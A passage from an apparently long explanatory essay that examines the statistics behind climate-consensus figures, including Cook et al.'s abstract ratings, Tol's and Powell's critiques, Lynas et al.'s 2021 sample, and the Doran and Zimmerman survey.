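| Endorse | 791 | 1,342 |
| No position or uncertain | 1,339 | 761 |
| Reject | 12 | 39 |

Authors rated 1,381 of their own papers as taking a position, and 97.2% of those as endorsing human-caused warming. When the raters had marked an abstract as silent or undecided, the authors classed the paper as an endorsement 53.8% of the time.

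This is good evidence that papers often endorse the claim even when their abstracts state no position on it. It also counts against the suspicion that the raters inflated the number of endorsements, since the authors reported many more. But the authors also reported more than three times as many rejections as the raters did, so the consensus percentage stayed about the same.

The self-ratings cannot show whether a particular abstract was rated correctly. If a paper discusses the cause of warming but its abstract does not, the two ratings should differ. Seven authors, including Tol, complained publicly that the team had misrated their papers. Cook and colleagues replied that these authors were judging full papers, and that the critics had picked seven people when 1,200 had answered the survey.

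The self-ratings also cannot show what the other 86% of the invited authors think. Abstracts of the self-rated papers endorsed human-caused warming somewhat more often (36.9%) than abstracts in the full set (32.6%), so the authors who replied were not quite typical. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues calculated in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* that, if they were typical, about 7,600 of the 11,944 papers would take a position and 96.7% of those would endorse human-caused warming.

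### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who agree on 67% of abstracts may not be doing as well as it seems. When two-thirds of all abstracts belong in one category, even people who rated at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

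The 2013 paper has percentages of disagreement but no kappa. Its totals allow a rough estimate for the first round. If both raters had used the seven levels in their final proportions, chance agreement would be about 51%, so

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.67 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.33$$

First-round agreement between the raters was modest. Some of the disagreements were harmless, such as when one rater chose level 2 and the other chose level 3, which are both endorsements. A kappa for the second round would be of little use because the raters had seen each other's reasons by then.

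Tol calculated kappa between the raters' abstract ratings and the authors' self-ratings. The two matched exactly on only 37% of papers, and kappa was 0.10. Versions of kappa that give partial credit for near misses ranged from 0.16 to 0.26. He concluded that the data had failed their own validation test. The low agreement doesn't establish this, because the raters judged only the abstracts while the authors judged their full papers, and some of the disagreement reflects real differences between the two texts.

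Even a respectable kappa for the whole scale would be little evidence that raters identified rejections reliably, because rejections were under 1% of the abstracts. If two people each marked a random 1% of abstracts as rejections, they would agree on 98% of the abstracts, almost always because neither had marked one, and kappa would be zero. The consensus percentage depends heavily on how well raters identify these few abstracts, and Tol's calculation went wrong in how it handled them.

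### Tol's 91%

Tol argued that the 2013 study had failed to demonstrate the consensus, but he did not dispute the conclusion itself. He wrote in 2014 that the literature "overwhelmingly supports the hypothesis that climate change is caused by humans" and that he had very little reason to doubt the consensus. Skeptical Science notes that he advised the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group opposed to action on climate change, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

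His own estimate of the consensus, after correcting for rating errors, was 91%. He reached it as follows:

1. He assumed that raters make random mistakes. If each rating has an 18.5% chance of being wrong, two raters will disagree on about 33% of abstracts, as they did.
2. On about 0.6% of abstracts, both raters will make the same mistake, and nobody will notice.
3. He assumed that the people who settled the disagreements were wrong equally often. That adds 18.5% of 33%, or 6.1%, for a total of 6.7% of abstracts with a wrong final rating.
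4. When raters settled their disagreements, the ratings had moved on average towards the rejection end of the scale. He applied the same pattern of movement to the remaining errors at every level, and the consensus fell from 98% to 91%. (He started from 98% because he left out the 40 uncertain abstracts.)

The first three steps are crude but reasonable. The fourth is flawed because an abstract that moves from level 3 to level 4 on the 7-point scale gets numerically closer to rejection, when it has only gone from endorsement to taking no position. Many of the changes were of this kind. According to Cook and colleagues, settling the disagreements removed 281 endorsements, but it also removed 32 rejections, or 29% of all rejections. The consensus rose slightly, from 96.6% to 97.1%.

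A similar upward shift from level 4 has a different effect, because it changes an abstract's classification from no position to rejection. Tol's correction reclassified 293 abstracts this way. Cook and colleagues redid the calculation with the same overall error rate, but adjusted each level according to how its ratings had changed when raters settled their disagreements.

| | Original ratings | Tol's correction | Cook and colleagues' correction |
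|---|---|---|---|
| Silent abstracts moved to endorsement | – | 239 | 271 |
| Silent abstracts moved to rejection | – | 293 | 5 |
| Endorsements after all changes | 3,896 | 4,025 | 3,860 |
| Rejections after all changes | 78 | 379 | 73 |
| Endorsements as a share of both | 98.0% | 91.4% | 98.1% |

With the 40 uncertain abstracts included, the last figure is 97.2%.

The two corrections add similar numbers of silent abstracts to the endorsements, which has little effect because there are already 3,896. Tol's correction also adds 293 abstracts to the 78 rejections, more than quadrupling them, because he assumed that more than half of the 532 silent abstracts he counted as misrated were really rejections. If only one in ten had been rejections and the rest endorsements, with everything else unchanged, there would be 131 rejections and a consensus of 97.1%. When a category is this rare, the result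 depends more on which category the misrated abstracts belong in than on how many there are.

Cook and colleagues make a stronger case than Tol. When raters changed the rating of an abstract that took no position, they moved it to endorsement 98% of the time. Tol did not identify any of the roughly 300 extra rejections, and his total of 379 rejections is far above the roughly 110 that raters had recorded at any stage.

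Their correction takes the direction of the errors from the same raters, so if all of them tended to overlook the same kind of rejection, their disagreements wouldn't reveal it. The self-ratings provide a check from outside the team. Authors classed 39 papers as rejections. The raters had called about 11 of those papers' abstracts endorsements and at most 12 rejections, so between 16 and 28 came from the silent group. Authors classed about 720 papers in that group as endorsements, at least 25 times the number they classed as rejections.

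### Raters, sample and withheld data

Tol also objected that the raters were not independent. He cited messages from the volunteers' private forum in which they discussed how to rate some abstracts. Cook and colleagues answered that the messages had been stolen and quoted out of context, and that the volunteers had discussed only a few examples during initial training. The 2013 paper does mention that the team had to clarify and amend its criteria as cases came up.

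A few training examples could not have affected many of the 11,944 abstracts. Tol made a more serious objection in 2016, that the raters "were drawn from the same group" (quoted by HotWhopper, 2016, a blog hostile to him). Two people who think alike can make the same mistakes even when they work separately, so high agreement between them would not show that their ratings were correct. A second rater from a skeptical blog would have been a better check than a second from Skeptical Science.

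Tol also found it unusual that Cook and colleagues had rated the abstracts themselves. They replied that Oreskes had done the same, and that an abstract, unlike a survey respondent, cannot be influenced by the person asking. The second point is true, but the concern was that the raters could be biased.

Tol looked for signs that the raters had grown tired or changed their standards. He found that the average rating over successive runs of 500 ratings fell outside the expected 95% range about 24% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cook and colleagues repeated the test using the consensus percentage, which fell outside the range only 1.7% of the time. They showed that the average rating mostly tracked the share of abstracts that took no position. The average rating also measures agreement poorly, because a level 1 and a level 5 average 3, as do two level 3s, but the consensus is 50% in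 the first pair and 100% in the second.

Both test results can be correct. Since the abstracts came in random order, the swings that Tol found suggest that raters were more inclined at some times to rate an abstract as taking no position, or that stricter raters were more active then. This makes the 32.6% endorsement rate among all abstracts less reliable than the 97.1% rate among abstracts that took a position.

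Tol objected that including the word "global" in the search had excluded about 75% of the literature. Without it, his search found 53,359 papers instead of 13,458. The narrower search slightly underrepresented fields close to the physical causes of warming, such as meteorology and geoscience, and overrepresented the most cited papers. He expected the underrepresentation to lower the measured consensus and the overrepresentation to raise it, and concluded that "the direction of the bias is unknown". Cook and colleagues replied that many papers on "climate change" concern one region, and that Tol had not shown that any other search would change the result. The 97.1% therefore applies to the papers that the search found, and neither Tol nor Cook and colleagues measured the consensus among the rest.

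Cook and colleagues published the ratings but withheld the raters' identities, so Tol could not test whether some raters were systematically more generous than others. He had also asked for the time of each rating. The team said that they had promised the raters anonymity, that the University of Queensland's ethics rules required them to keep that promise, and that they had never collected the times. They had published everything needed to repeat the count. Before the paper appeared, Skeptical Science had invited readers of 50 popular climate blogs, 25 of them skeptical, to rate ten random abstracts each.

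Repeating the count is the better test of whether 97.1% is right, but it doesn't answer Tol's question about differences between raters. Releasing the ratings with code numbers in place of names would have answered it, though anyone who knew that Green had coded about half of the abstracts could have identified her ratings. The team could still have run the test itself and published the result, which would have been worth doing because one person coded so many of the abstracts.

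Tol asked for such a test again in *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016). He added that many abstracts were unaccounted for and that the team had not explained how it kept raters from looking up additional information. In his 2014 paper he had noted that the identification numbers in the data ran up to 12,876, 411 more than the 12,465 papers in the search. Gaps in the numbering don't necessarily mean that papers are missing, but 411 is large compared with the 78 rejections. Skeptical Science objected that he had not estimated how much any of this would change the result. Tol wrote that clearing up these matters would make the study "our best estimate of the consensus".

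### The type of paper

Tol's most useful table splits the abstracts by type of research, which the raters had recorded along with the level of endorsement. Leaving out the 40 uncertain abstracts, it gives:

| Type of research | Endorse | Reject | Endorsements as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it | 3,147 | 20 | 99.4% |
| Methods of study, and past climates | 749 | 58 | 92.8% |

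About 80% of the endorsements came from papers on impacts or mitigation, whose authors had mostly not investigated what causes warming. Tol described the result as climate researchers' vote of confidence in the smaller group who study attribution. He also thought the result was inflated, because people who accept human-caused warming are more likely to study impacts or mitigation. Cook and colleagues defended rating each abstract by its wording, whatever its subject.

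The rules allowed raters to put impact papers that stated no position at level 4, and they put 4,528 there. Tol's description still seems fair, because an ecologist who writes that human emissions are warming a lake is usually relying on other people's work.

He overstated his result when he concluded that "up to 10% of papers explicitly disagree" with human-caused warming. The 10% comes from the second row of the table after a further correction, and is a share of only the papers that take a position. It also includes implicit rejections, which made up 45 of the 58 rejections. His own corrected figure for explicit statements alone is about 6%.

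The second row also covers more than attribution research, including papers on measuring the thickness of polar ice by radar and reconstructing ancient temperatures from pollen. Tol did not separate out the papers that test what caused recent warming, but Cook and colleagues quote a blog comment in which he wrote that such papers "almost unanimously find that humans played a dominant role".

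## Papers that take no position and the claim of above 99 percent

Most of the argument over abstract coding is about how to treat papers that take no position, such as the 7,930 that the 2013 team left out of its percentage. Each way of treating them produces a different percentage from the 2013 totals.

| Treatment of the silent abstracts | Calculation from the 2013 totals | Result |
|---|---|---|
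| Left out | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Counted as not endorsing | 3,896 of 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Counted as accepting | 11,826 of 11,944 | 99.0% |

The last row counts the 40 uncertain abstracts against the claim. Counting them as accepting it would give 99.3%.

According to Skeptical Science, the method preferred by Lamar Smith, a Republican congressman from Texas, puts the consensus below 1%. One way to get a figure that low is to count only the 64 abstracts (0.5%) that explicitly called humans the main cause, but that changes the claim being measured as well as how papers that take no position are counted.

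### Powell's comparison with plate tectonics

James Powell, a geochemist, thinks that 97% is too low. In 2012, he compared human-caused warming to plate tectonics, calling each the ruling paradigm of its field, and he later used the comparison to object to the 2013 study. He read 500 recent articles on plate tectonics and found none that endorsed or rejected the theory. He also found no endorsements or rejections of Darwinian evolution in 261 abstracts from the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. The 2013 study's method of dividing endorsements by endorsements plus rejections would mean dividing zero by zero in both fields, though hardly any geologist or biologist doubts either theory.

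Powell also pointed out that one scientist's papers could fall into different categories. The climate scientist James Hansen had 22 papers in the 2013 set, of which raters classed 16 as endorsements and 6 as taking no position. One of those six was about the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, a subject that gave him no reason to discuss human emissions. Powell concluded that the ratings depended on a paper's subject and wording rather than on its author's beliefs.

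Powell preferred to count only rejections, because he thought a scientist with evidence against a ruling theory would be eager to publish it. His *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous* (2015) reports that only 4 of 69,406 authors rejected human-caused warming in papers on global warming from 2013 and 2014, which puts the consensus above 99.99%. Of the 24,210 papers, 5 rejected it, which gives 99.98% agreement. He later combined five searches covering 1991 to 2015 and found 31 rejections among 54,195 papers (99.94% agreement).

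Powell contrasted those 31 rejections with the 1,572 he would have expected if the consensus were 97.1%. That comparison is unfair to the 2013 study, because its 97.1% excludes papers that take no position and his 54,195 includes them. Only 24 of the 78 rejections in the 2013 study were explicit. If explicit rejections had been as common among the 42,251 papers from 2012 to 2015 in Powell's own searches, he should have found about 85, but he found 7. He doesn't seem to have been less willing to count a paper as a rejection, since he found 23 explicit rejections when he repeated the 2013 search. Dissent may have become rarer after 2011, or his searches for 2013 to 2015, which added the phrase "climate change", may have brought in more papers unrelated to causes.

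### The reply to Powell

Andy Skuce, a geologist who had worked on the 2013 study, replied in Skeptical Science's *James Powell is wrong about the 99.99% AGW consensus* (2016). He accused Powell of making the same mistake as critics who count silent papers as doubtful, since both guess at opinions the abstracts don't give. Skuce, Cook and colleagues expanded the reply in *Does It Matter if the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming Is 97% or 99.99%?* (2016), arguing that Powell's method misses papers that reject human-caused warming without saying so outright. In the 2013 data, 54 of the 78 rejections were implicit, for example because the paper proposed a natural mechanism as the main cause of warming. Powell's rule would count all 54 as accepting human-caused warming.

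Skuce and his co-authors also tried the 2013 method on plate tectonics. According to Skeptical Science, they took abstracts published in 2015 in two general geology journals and counted an uncritical mention of subduction, sea-floor spreading or an ancient supercontinent as an implicit endorsement.

| Journal | Abstracts | Implicit endorsements | Silent | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Geology* | 265 | 65 (25%) | 200 | 0 |
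| *Journal of the Geological Society* | 66 | 30 (45%) | 36 | 0 |

Excluding the abstracts that take no position gives a consensus of 100%, so the method does not necessarily produce zero divided by zero. Powell found no endorsements because he looked for direct statements that the theory is true, which nobody writes any more.

The test is too small to distinguish near-unanimity from 97% agreement. With no rejections among 95 abstracts that take a position, the 95% upper bound on the rejection rate is about 3%. Abstracts that take no position outnumber endorsements by more than two to one, which supports Powell's point that most papers in a settled field don't restate its theory. Skuce accepted that most scientists whose climate abstracts take no position probably agree that humans are causing the warming, but not that all do.

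### How often dissenters leave their view out of the abstract

The dispute between Powell and Skuce depends partly on something measurable. Some papers take a position in the full text but not in the abstract. Let $s_a$ be the share of accepting papers with silent abstracts, and $s_r$ the same share for rejecting papers. If $A$ papers accept the claim and $R$ reject it, the raters will find

$$\frac{\text{rejecting abstracts}}{\text{endorsing abstracts}} = \frac{R}{A}\times\frac{1-s_r}{1-s_a}$$

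Excluding abstracts that take no position gives the right ratio if $s_r = s_a$, meaning that dissenters are as likely as everyone else to leave their view out of the abstract. Powell's rule is correct only if every dissenter states the rejection in the abstract ($s_r = 0$).

The 2013 self-ratings give a rough estimate of how often endorsing and rejecting papers had abstracts that took no position. Raters found no position in the abstracts of about 54% of the papers that authors classed as endorsements. For the 39 papers that authors classed as rejections, the share was between 41% and 72%. The two shares are about equal, as far as such small numbers can show, which supports the 97% method and counts against Powell's rule.

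Skuce thought that the 2013 method might even overstate dissent, because authors use the limited space in an abstract for what is new, and a result that contradicts the consensus is new by definition. But he also described a paper whose dissent was not visible in the abstract. The 2013 raters had classed this paper, by the astrophysicist Nir Shaviv, as an explicit endorsement, although Shaviv meant it to show that the sun had caused part of the warming. Shaviv complained, "I couldn't write these things more explicitly in the paper because of the refereeing".

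### The 2021 sample

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature*, applied the 2013 scale to newer papers. They searched the Web of Science for English-language articles added between 2012 and November 2020, using the two phrases from 2013 and "climate change", and found 88,125. They drew a random sample of 3,000 and removed 282 that were not about the climate itself, which left 2,718.

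| Position in the abstract | Abstracts | Share of the 2,718 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 845 | 31.1% |
| No position | 1,869 | 68.8% |
| Reject | 4 | 0.15% |

Their headline figure of 99.85% (2,714 of 2,718 papers, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.62% to 99.96%) counts every paper that doesn't reject human-caused warming as part of the consensus. Excluding papers that take no position gives 99.53% (845 of 849, with an interval of 98.80% to 99.87%). Only 31% of the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, slightly less than in 2013.

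Part of the apparent rise from 97% to 99.85% comes from a change in how silent papers are counted. The figure rises from 97.1% to 99.5% if silent papers are left out of both studies, and from 99.0% to 99.85% if they are counted as acceptance in both. Random sampling alone is unlikely to explain either increase, but differences in rating might explain some of it. Two people rated each abstract in the 2013 study, while Lynas did all the ratings for the 2021 paper. He also counted any abstract that referred to future emissions scenarios as an explicit endorsement, which may help explain why explicit endorsements made up 16% of his sample and 8% of the 2013 abstracts.

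Lynas and colleagues then looked for skeptical papers among all 88,125 papers. They wrote a program that found words more common in the papers the 2013 team had rated as rejections than in the others. From the 150 most predictive words, they removed those that seemed to be there by chance, such as "walk", and kept those that seemed useful, such as "cosmic" and "rays". The program then scored every paper on these words, and Lynas rated the 1,000 with the highest scores. He found 28 skeptical papers, 16 of them among the top 100.

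The keyword search can only put an upper limit on the consensus, because any skeptical papers it missed would lower the figure. It found 28 skeptical papers and the random sample added three, so by the paper's calculation the consensus is at most 99.966%. The search probably missed many more. It missed three of the four skeptical papers in the random sample, and at a rate of four in 3,000, the whole set would contain about 118. Because the search was based on the vocabulary of older skeptical papers, it would also tend to miss new arguments.

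Lynas and colleagues defended counting papers that take no position as accepting human-caused warming. They thought it highly unlikely that researchers who doubted human-caused warming would repeatedly publish studies of its effects without ever raising the question of cause. They also argued that the absence of a clear rejection is easier to judge than an implicit endorsement, because finding the latter requires a rater to guess at what an abstract implies.

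The first argument applies only to the 915 abstracts about impacts, which are about half of those that take no position. Another 891 were about methods of study or the climate of the distant past, and researchers writing on those subjects might have had no reason to mention the cause of recent warming, whatever they believed. If, of the papers that take no position, only those on impacts and mitigation count as accepting the claim, as in Oreskes's 2004 study, the figure is 67%.

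### The objections of Dentelski and colleagues

In *Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023), Dentelski, Damari and colleagues argued that a consensus above 99% does not follow from the data in the 2021 paper. They took no position on how strong the consensus is, but allowed that surveys make some degree of consensus plausible.

They objected first that the claim was vague. Lynas and colleagues reported agreement on the "principal role" of human greenhouse gas emissions, but they counted any paper that treated human-caused warming as a fact as agreeing. Only 19 of the 845 papers they counted stated explicitly that humans are the main cause. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the 2013 study.

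Dentelski and colleagues also called it circular to assume that papers taking no position agree when the study is meant to find out whether they do. Skuce had made the same complaint about Powell. Dentelski and colleagues proposed that the data show only that the consensus lies between 32% and 99.8%. The lower figure should be 31%, because their 892 endorsements include 47 from papers that Lynas and colleagues had excluded as not about the climate. This wide range is of little use as an estimate because its lower end assumes that every author who took no position disagrees, which Dentelski and colleagues themselves considered unlikely.

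Their most original argument concerns what they call the "mellow abstract bias", the tendency of skeptical authors to tone down their abstracts to avoid antagonizing referees. They took 50 papers from two websites that list skeptical research, read each to confirm that it rejected the claim, and had two people rate the abstracts on the scale used by Lynas and colleagues. When the two raters' scores are averaged, 54% of the papers would have been classified as taking no position or endorsing the claim. The share ranges from 50% to 88% depending on how the scores are combined.

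That's close to the 41% to 72% suggested by the 2013 self-ratings, so many skeptical papers probably do have neutral abstracts. But these are percentages of skeptical papers, so they don't show what share of the papers with neutral abstracts are skeptical. Dentelski and colleagues recognized the difference, but still thought that a substantial portion of the papers with neutral abstracts might reject the claim.

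Their result allows a rough correction. If only 46% of skeptical papers can be identified from their abstracts, the 4 that Lynas found represent about 9, and the share of papers that don't reject the claim falls from 99.85% to 99.7%. If only 12% can be identified, the 4 represent about 33, and the share falls to 98.8%. Also using the bottom of the confidence interval lowers it to about 97%. These corrections assume that the 50 listed papers are typical of skeptical papers, which nobody has tested. Even so, the bias would have to be much stronger than they measured to bring the share near 31%.

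Dentelski and colleagues also found that their two raters chose the same level for only 42% of the 50 papers, with a kappa of 0.19. The 50 were a difficult group in which the abstract often conflicted with the paper, so this low agreement doesn't show how reliable Lynas's ratings were across his whole sample. But Lynas's result depends on four rejections, so skeptical papers matter most, and ratings by one person can't show how many he missed. Lynas and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

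### When silence is evidence of agreement

Counting only rejections cannot distinguish a question researchers have settled from one they have never discussed. If someone read 10,000 abstracts about volcanoes and found none that rejected the claim that there is life on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, Powell's rule would give a consensus of 100%, even though the authors had never been asked and many would have no opinion.

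Silence is better evidence of agreement when there are independent signs that scientists once argued about the question and then stopped because the evidence persuaded them. Plate tectonics meets this condition. Geologists argued about continental drift in the early twentieth century, when they knew almost nothing about the ocean floor. According to Skeptical Science, almost all geologists accepted plate tectonics within a decade once they had the data. Skuce recalled that the last geologist he had met who denied continental drift had taught him in 1972.

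Agreement on human-caused warming also grew after a period of dispute, from the uncertainty Fernau and colleagues expressed in 1993 to the IPCC's "very likely" in 2007. The share of abstracts in the 2013 data that took no position rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year over the same period. This fits Oreskes's suggestion about what experts leave unsaid, and Skeptical Science adds that most journals strictly limit abstract length. But the rise alone is weak evidence, because it would also have happened if more ecologists and economists had begun writing about climate change without discussing its cause.

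The authors' own ratings are better evidence, because they cover the full text of many papers whose abstracts took no position. They support treating silence as agreement that humans cause warming, but are weaker evidence of agreement that humans caused most of it. On a question that has never been settled, such as catastrophic risk from AI, silence in the literature would be much weaker evidence of agreement.

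### Papers that were never published

Literature reviews count every paper in the search, so their response rate is always 100%, which Powell considered an advantage. But they miss manuscripts that journals rejected and papers that nobody thought worth writing. The NESS, a science blog, raised this possibility about the 2013 study, since scientists who reject human-caused warming might be less likely to say so in a peer-reviewed paper, or to get it published. If so, the published literature would overstate agreement (publication bias), and so would every count based on it, regardless of how the raters treated papers that take no position.

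Suppose that 10% of all manuscripts that took a position rejected human-caused warming, or one for every nine that endorsed it. The 2013 team found about one published rejection for every 50 endorsements, so a biased selection would require journals to have published endorsing manuscripts at more than five times the rate of rejecting ones. For the 2021 sample, with 4 rejections and 845 endorsements, journals would have had to publish endorsing manuscripts at about 23 times the rate.

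A ratio of five is possible, especially if many of the rejected manuscripts were poor and the referees were right to reject them. A ratio of 23 is harder to believe, because authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, and some journals, such as *Energy & Environment*, have published critics of the consensus. But this calculation leaves out scientists who doubted the claim and never wrote a manuscript. A survey can include them if they answer it.

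## The two-question survey of 2009 and its repeat in 2019

In April 2008, Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, a master's student at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her supervisor Peter Doran invited 10,257 earth scientists to answer a short online questionnaire about global warming. Scientists didn't need to have published on climate to take part, so those who had never published their doubts could still express them. In January 2009, Doran and Zimmerman reported that 75 of 77 climate specialists (97.4%) considered human activity a significant factor in changing global temperatures.

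### The invitation and the answers

In her 2008 thesis, *The Consensus on the Consensus*, Zimmerman describes how she found the scientists. Two of the largest geoscience societies declined to share their membership lists, so she cut up a printed directory of geoscience departments, scanned the pages and extracted the e-mail addresses. The directory covered universities and public research bodies but left out scientists in private industry. She sent two reminders and closed the survey after two weeks. After removing incomplete answers and those from librarians, administrators and other non-scientists, she had 3,146 responses, a response rate of 30.7%. About 90% came from US institutions, and 91% of the respondents had a doctorate.

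Doran had tried an earlier version of the questions on his introductory geology class. The final questionnaire took less than two minutes. It asked whether mean global temperatures had "generally risen, fallen, or remained relatively constant" compared with levels before the 1800s. It then asked whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures". Respondents could answer yes, no or unsure to this second question. The remaining questions covered their reasons, their guesses about colleagues' opinions, and their background.

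About 90% of respondents said that temperatures had risen. Agreement on human activity varied more:

| Group | Respondents | Answered yes on human activity |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 3,146 | 82% |
| Meteorologists | 36 | 64% (23 of 36) |
| Economic geologists (coal, metals, oil and gas) | 103 | 47% (48 of 103) |
| Climate specialists | 79 | 97.4% (75 of 77) |

The specialists had named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change.

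The 47% agreement among economic geologists and the 97.4% among specialists have different denominators. Anyone who said that temperatures had remained constant skipped the question about human activity. The 47% counts economic geologists who didn't answer that question, while the 97.4% excludes two specialists who didn't. Zimmerman found 54.5% agreement among the economic geologists who did answer. Agreement among all 79 specialists was 94.9%.

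Burton (2012), a critic of the survey, argued in *Do 97% of experts agree with the IPCC* that the two missing specialists should count as skeptics. That seems reasonable, since people who think temperatures haven't changed can hardly think humans changed them. Counting them this way lowers the headline figure by about 2.5 points.

The 82% also needs a small correction. It appears to be a simple average of the American percentage (83.8%) and the international one (80.4%), although nine in ten respondents were American. The thesis's overall figures for several other questions also match simple averages. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 83.5%, excluding the roughly 5% of respondents who skipped the question. Counting them as not agreeing gives about 79%.

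Zimmerman also asked respondents what share of their fellow geoscientists thought that human activity contributes to climate change. The average guess was 80%, close to the actual share among respondents. People who had answered yes guessed 84% on average, and people who had answered no guessed 46%. Those who answered no therefore greatly overestimated how many geoscientists agreed with them, at least judging by those who replied.

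### The small group behind the 97%

Burton complained that the researchers had excluded 97.5% of the respondents after receiving their answers. The researchers did report the result for all respondents, 82%, so they hid nothing. But many people who quote the 97% leave out the 82%, and a reader could easily think that 97% of 3,146 scientists agreed.

A group of 77 is large enough to show strong agreement but too small to measure it precisely. The exact binomial method, which works for percentages close to 100%, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 99.7%. Counting the two specialists who skipped the question as not agreeing lowers the range to about 88% to 98% by the Wilson method.

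The figure for meteorologists, which critics of the consensus often cite, is much less precise. The Wilson interval for 23 of 36 runs from 48% to 78%. The 36 were also an odd sample. The questionnaire had no box for meteorology, so they had typed it in, while others who study the atmosphere could have ticked "climate science" or typed "atmospheric science". Only one of the 36 published mainly on climate change.

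### Whether the definition of a specialist came first

Limiting the count to specialists is easier to defend if the researchers chose their definition of a specialist before seeing the answers. Otherwise, they could have tried several definitions and published the one that gave the highest agreement.

In her thesis, Zimmerman treated everyone who had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change as an expert population. She recalled realizing "early on in the survey process" that she would emphasize this group's answers and so should check its members' publication records. But the 97.4% comes from only the members who also named climate science as their field, and she doesn't say when she decided to combine the two conditions.

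The choice affects the result:

| Definition of an expert | Respondents | Answered yes, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Climate science as field | 144 | 88.6% |
| More than half of recent papers on climate change | 244 | 90.4% or 92% |
| Both | 79 | 97.4% |

(The thesis gives both 90.4% and 92% for the middle group, without explaining the difference.)

Requiring both conditions raises agreement by five to nine points compared with requiring only one. The percentages imply that about 49 of the 63 less active climate scientists who answered the question (78%) said yes. Among active climate researchers from other fields, the share was between 87% and 90%.

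There was little room to adjust the definition of a specialist after seeing the results, though. The questionnaire offered only one cutoff for publications, 50%, so nobody could have moved it to 40% or 60%. Combining field with publication record is also an obvious way to identify specialists, and Zimmerman reported the result for each group, so readers can choose a different definition.

She also searched for the papers of everyone who claimed to publish mainly on climate change, without looking at their other answers. She rejected about 25 of some 267 claims, and only in extreme cases, such as people who had published nothing since their doctoral theses.

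There is no sign that the researchers manufactured the 97%, but it is the highest of several defensible figures. Either of the broader definitions gives about 90%.

### What a yes committed people to

Doran and Zimmerman opened their article with a poll on whether Americans thought climate scientists agreed that human activities were a "major cause" of warming. Helsdon (2009), in *Further Comment on “Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change”*, objected that their own survey question used the much weaker phrase "significant contributing factor".

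Some of the respondents' remarks show that he was right. One scientist who answered yes explained that carbon dioxide must have a greenhouse effect and therefore contributes, then added, "Dominating? Don't know yet". Another wrote to Zimmerman that human activity had probably had a significant effect, but that he was not convinced it explained all of the warming. He suggested asking how large the human influence was. Burton said that he and most other skeptics would answer yes to the question as it stood. He also noticed that the question doesn't mention warming, so a scientist could say yes because particles from pollution cool the planet.

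But the word "significant" did deter some people from agreeing. Many of the 11% who answered that they were unsure explained that they thought humans were a factor but didn't know how significant. A question about whether humans contribute at all would probably have got more agreement.

The wording also exaggerates the gap between scientists and the public. In a March 2008 Gallup poll, 58% of Americans said rising temperatures were due more to pollution from human activities than to natural changes. Zimmerman treated that answer as equivalent to a yes from a scientist, although Gallup had offered the public a stronger claim than the one put to the scientists.

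Later accounts have sometimes stated the scientists' claim more strongly than they did. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* describes the 97.4% as agreement that "humans were causing global warming". A respondent who said yes in 2008 only because they thought humans contribute to the warming might well object to that description.

The question about temperature had a different flaw. It asked for a comparison with levels before the 1800s, which to a geologist could mean any time in Earth's history. "Pre-1800's leaves 4 billion years to consider," one respondent complained, but answered anyway. Another abandoned the survey because of the wording. A respondent thinking of the age of the dinosaurs could correctly say that temperatures had fallen, so the results may have understated agreement about recent warming.

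Doran and Zimmerman (2009) defended their survey's lack of detail in *Reply to Comments on “Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change”*. They had asked only a few key questions because they wanted as many busy scientists as possible to respond.

### The 69% who did not answer

Even so, most of the invited scientists didn't respond. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, called response rates in surveys of scientists "pitiful" and a persistent obstacle to measuring consensus. Doran and Zimmerman correctly replied to one critic that their rate was typical for this kind of survey, but such a rate can still produce a biased result.

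Nobody knows how many specialists the invitation reached, but if they responded at the overall rate, the 79 who answered came from a group of about 258. Agreement among all 258 could then have been anywhere from 29% (75 of 258), if none of the roughly 179 who didn't answer would have said yes, to 98% (254 of 258), if all of them would have.

More generally, let $r$ be the response rate, $p$ the share of respondents who agree and $q$ the share of non-respondents who agree. The share of the whole group that agrees is

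$$rp + (1-r)q$$

Here $r$ is 0.307 and $p$ is 0.949, counting the two specialists who skipped the question. If only 50% of the whole group agreed, $q$ would have to be about 0.30, meaning that about 30% of the missing specialists would have agreed, compared with 95% of those who responded.

Another way to judge this is to ask how reluctant the others must have been to respond:

| Agreement among all 258 specialists | Response rate of those who agree | Response rate of everyone else |
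|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% | 8% |
| 50% | 58% | 3% |

The true figure could be 90% if people who agreed were twice as likely to respond as people who did not, which could easily have happened. For it to be 50%, they would have to have been about 19 times as likely to respond. That is hard to believe because the survey was confidential and took two minutes, and the invitation list included known skeptics, who had an obvious reason to respond. The 2013 count of abstracts, which did not depend on replies, also gave a figure of about 97%, though for a differently worded claim.

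Zimmerman received more than 500 e-mails from people she had invited to take the survey. Those who declined most often said they didn't know enough about climate research, a reason that would rarely apply to specialists. A few objected that a survey was the wrong way to deal with a scientific question, and people who reject the consensus might be more likely to think so.

Non-response may have affected the 82% figure for all respondents more than the figure for specialists. A geochemist who declined because he felt unqualified would probably have answered "unsure" if pressed, so the earth scientists who responded may have been more convinced than those who didn't. Comparing people who answered immediately with those who needed a reminder would have been an easy way to test this, because the survey software recorded when each person finished.

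### The 2019 repeat

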